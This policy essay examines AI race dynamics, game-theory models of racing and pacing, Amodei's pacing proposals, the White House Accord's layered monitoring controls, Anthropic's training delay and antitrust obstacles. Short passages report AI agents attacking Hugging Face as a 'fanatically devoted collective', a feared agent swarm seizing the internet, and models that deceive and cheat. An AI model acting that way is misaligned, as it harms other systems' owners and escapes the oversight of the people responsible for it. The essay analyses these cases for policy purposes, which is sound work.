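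That makes a treaty like MIRI's unlikely soon, but the presidents could still agree to more than they have so far. They could define what counts as an incident, name the officials who will respond on the channel, and test it with an exercise, without revealing any models or giving up any chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

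## The companies' attempt to slow down under investment pressure

The agreements between Washington and Beijing put no limit on how fast either country's companies may develop AI. In 2026 some of the companies asked for one. Employees of the leading developers published a letter in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, and in November he announced that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models and promising enormous sums for future computing. A company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still have good reasons not to slow down alone, as a simple model of a race shows.

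### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If the winner chooses 0.9, everyone faces a one-in-ten chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

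A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins and has no reason to take risks. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity, *e*, is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could choose slightly less than 0.3 and win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the follower cannot overtake it even by abandoning safety. In general, a leader ahead by Δ chooses Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, so less enmity allows more caution. With *e* at 0.5, the leader could choose 0.4, because the follower would rather let it win than win recklessly.

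More teams make the race more dangerous because they reduce the likely gap between the best two. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Knowledge can also increase the danger. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, weighs a certain loss of safety against a small improvement in its chance of winning. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut would put it in front. With *e* at 1, the average risk of disaster works out as follows:

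| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises further when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the gaps between teams would halve, and two teams that knew each other's positions would run an average risk of 83% instead of 67%.

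These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model's race ends when one team wins, whereas AI companies have so far shared a growing market. Its teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no real developer does. Its result about information needs particular care because it concerns what teams know about each other's *capabilities*. Real companies, unlike the model's teams, can make agreements, and they would need to know whether their rivals were keeping them. An evaluator may therefore make competitors more anxious by publishing how fast a company is moving, but may calm them by confirming that the company is keeping an agreement.

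### When keeping an agreement pays

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a well-known puzzle in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing, with these yearly profits in billions of dollars, after allowing for the cost of accidents:

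| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| A races | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B paces, A earns 10 by racing and 8 by pacing. If B races, A earns 4 by racing and 2 by pacing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and earn 4 each, although each would earn 8 if both paced.

A promise to pace does not change this unless breaking it costs something. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *p* the probability that somebody catches the cheat, and *F* the penalty that follows. A cheat can expect to gain *G* and lose *p* × *F*, so keeping the promise pays only if

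*p* × *F* > *G*.

Here *G* is $2 billion. The penalty has to exceed $4 billion if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and $20 billion if they catch one in ten. Chip registers, audits and whistleblower protections all raise *p*, which reduces the penalty a government needs.

Fines are limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. A company that expected superintelligence to bring it trillions of dollars, or power over the government that fined it, might accept any fine. A regulator would then have to stop the training run instead of punishing the company afterwards.

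Companies that expect to compete for years have another reason to keep their word. In the example, a company that cheats gains $2 billion this year, but if its rival then races as well, it loses $4 billion in every later year. Cheating pays only if the chance of the contest continuing for another year is always below one in three. For ordinary products that chance is high. Executives who believe that the next model or two could settle the contest may think it is much lower. The prospect of recursive self-improvement therefore weakens a restraint that works in other industries.

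### The calls of July and September

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). On the first day, 1,134 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories signed it, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, Nolan (2026) reported a higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the total later reached 1,386.

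The letter comes close to describing the prisoner's dilemma. It says that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so an executive could sign it without changing any plans. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

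In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026) thought that point had come. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by turning its computers into a network it controlled, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

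In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he now believes that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

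His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, as some bank supervisors have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which raises *p* because evaluators inside a laboratory are much more likely to notice a broken promise than outsiders who see only finished products.

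Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within about a week. The releases did not contradict Amodei's text, which says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. They are also what one would expect from the payoff table, since a company gives up little by asking everyone to slow down but loses customers to its rival if it holds back a finished product.

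Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains from any arrangement that preserves the companies' current ranking. In the race model, though, the leader can also be careful with the least risk of losing, so the same policy may serve both its commercial interest and safety.

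### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's response was to leave the matter largely to the companies. On 29 September the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

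- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

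The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, so *F* consists of embarrassment and any action a displeased president might take. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers while training models as fast as its chips allowed.

The accord may still be useful. Its first layer is aimed at break-ins like those during that summer's tests, and a board that has read an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. That matters because the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI,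 said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Deadlines for the accord were set on 3 December. The six companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start a month before they have common standards to apply. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient.

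### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would give pacing legal force. It has five elements:

| Element | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models |
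| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing | The government can block training or use when abilities pass a threshold and safety has not kept up |

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement. Suppose that on 1 March a company finishes a model that is much better at AI research than its predecessor. The company could test the model at once and perhaps sell it, but until May its researchers would have to use the old model to develop the next generation. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a way to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as filtering data, from a process in which models build their successors without human understanding.

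A law of this kind would add the penalty that the accord lacks and apply it to every American frontier developer, so no company would lose customers to a rival that refused to wait. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's proposals to let individual states pass stricter rules in most areas and to leave companies open to lawsuits even if they comply with the law.

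Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei and Lifland agree about most of the rules but differ on whether rules in one country can be enough, which depends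 on how hard the alignment problem turns out to be.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its files from theft. No particular incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on models' abilities to safety projects and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

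Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is fair relative to a company's lead, because if Anthropic were three months ahead, it would have risked nearly half of that lead. But forecasters estimate a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

| Measure | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
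| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

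Lifland's figures are medians, and those for the longer wait come from wide ranges. The estimate of two to three days is so low mainly because it assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the six-week postponement. Researchers can spend that time testing ideas and improving existing models, so the postponed run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. But his figures for the waiting periods generously assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement and, for the longer wait, that it begins in January 2027.

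In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate, so their results are not independent confirmation. They explain that a waiting period achieves less than one might hope because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. The delay they estimate is about a third of a year, while Amodei said he wanted a year or two. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that METR reviewed Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that a real slowdown would demand much more than a waiting period, since just to return to the old pace, Anthropic would have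 to take a year over what it now does in six months.

Olle Häggström is more critical of the offer. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that superintelligence might be six generations of Claude away once models build their successors, in which case waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

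The value of the delay also depends on how Anthropic uses it. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its models harder to steal, that protection will be in place before the stronger model exists, even if the model arrives almost as soon as it would have without the pause. Moving 100 specialists to safety work could matter more than the number of days gained. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is happening. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suspected that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages as usual. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could settle the question if they were free to publish what they found.

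Another reader of the same post, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. Dropping out would then leave everyone with the worse odds. The reasoning is valid given those odds, but every company can use it. If the staff of each laboratory think they are more careful than their rivals, they will all conclude that they must keep up, and at least some of them will be wrong.

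### Whether investors want speed or caution

Anthropic's accounts show how expensive a longer stop would be. In a 2 November filing, it reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes rather than money spent.

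The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or finds new investors, and both require models that customers prefer to its rivals'. This raises *G*, the gain from racing, because a company with large fixed bills suffers more from falling behind.

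Those bills also help explain why Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research as a whole. It spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $110 million a day. Leaving everything idle for six weeks would have wasted some $4.6 billion and stopped service to customers. Using the same chips for other research costs far less, but it also continues to make AI more capable. Signing contracts for chips years ahead makes a real halt more expensive for a company, whatever its executives later believe about the danger.

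Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, after the company raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, Ortutay reports. One day's trading is weak evidence that shareholders favour caution, since prices move for many reasons and a six-week delay to an unreleased model does not take any product off sale. But the rise does count against the idea that any mention of slowing down frightens investors away. Anthropic had also warned them in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a value above $2 trillion, according to Reuters reporting that Basu summarises.

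Investors had meanwhile become more nervous about AI. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology shares, fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood slightly below its level of a month earlier. Reuters attributed the November sell-off to doubts about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

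A shortage of investment could nevertheless slow the whole industry at once, which no agreement has done. If lenders demand higher interest, every developer can afford fewer chips. But executives who are short of money may also release products sooner and cut work that earns nothing this year, such as safety research. Investors' doubts therefore limit the size of training runs but don't make those runs any safer.

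OpenAI faces the same tension. Altman said in September that the company would delay its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder. But Basu notes reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors also expect returns, although they do not trade on every announcement.

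Amodei believes that competition can also reward safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes in the November essay that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but objects that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also drives its rivals towards superintelligence. The method seems well suited to practices that take little time or money, or that talented people care about, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

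### Competition law

If each company's best response to its rivals is to race, the obvious remedy is for them to agree to slow down, but US antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. An agreement between two companies not to train a better model before July would be very similar. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

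Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. There are sound reasons for this strictness, because companies that agree to go slowly may be avoiding the cost of improvement rather than protecting the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled that year.

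The law allows some cooperation. Competitors can usually write safety standards together and warn each other about attacks, so the regular meetings under the White House Accord need not cause legal trouble if they keep to such subjects. A company can also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. The legal risk is greatest for joint limits on training or release dates, which would also do the most to slow the race. The companies also cannot create the penalty *F* from the example by writing it into a private contract, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements.

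If a law orders every AI developer to wait 60 days, the companies are obeying a rule rather than making an agreement that could violate antitrust law. American law generally allows them to lobby together for such a rule. Congress could also exempt agreements to slow development from antitrust law, as it has exempted some cooperation between farmers. An American exemption would not be enough for companies that sell worldwide, because the European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition. These companies would need matching permission from several governments, which an international body could help arrange.

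### "Regulatory capture" and the denial of a race

Sacks, who had welcomed the companies' promises in September, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic and OpenAI could bear the cost of compliance more easily than a new competitor, and Anthropic already does some of what its proposed law would require.

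Other parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with the charge that the companies want to write their own rules. The waiting period would hold back whichever company had the most capable model while the others caught up, and in the autumn of 2026 that company was arguably Anthropic. A firm that wanted to write its own rules would also be unlikely to propose letting the government block its training runs or leaving states free to go further. The alternative that Sacks praised is open to the same suspicion, since under the accord the six signatories meet to set standards for themselves. The best protection against regulatory capture is to give the decisions to officials and testers who do not depend on the companies for money or information. That independence is hard to arrange because the companies employ most of the experts in the field.

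Altman denies that OpenAI is locked in a race. He could be right, since a company doesn't have to copy everything its rival does, and in the race model a developer can choose as much safety as it likes if it has a large enough lead or would be content to see a careful competitor win. If he is right, OpenAI can slow down whenever safety requires it, without waiting for Anthropic, China or a new law, and it cannot blame competition for releasing a model too soon. Otherwise, its promises to slow down need the same outside checks and penalties as other companies' promises.
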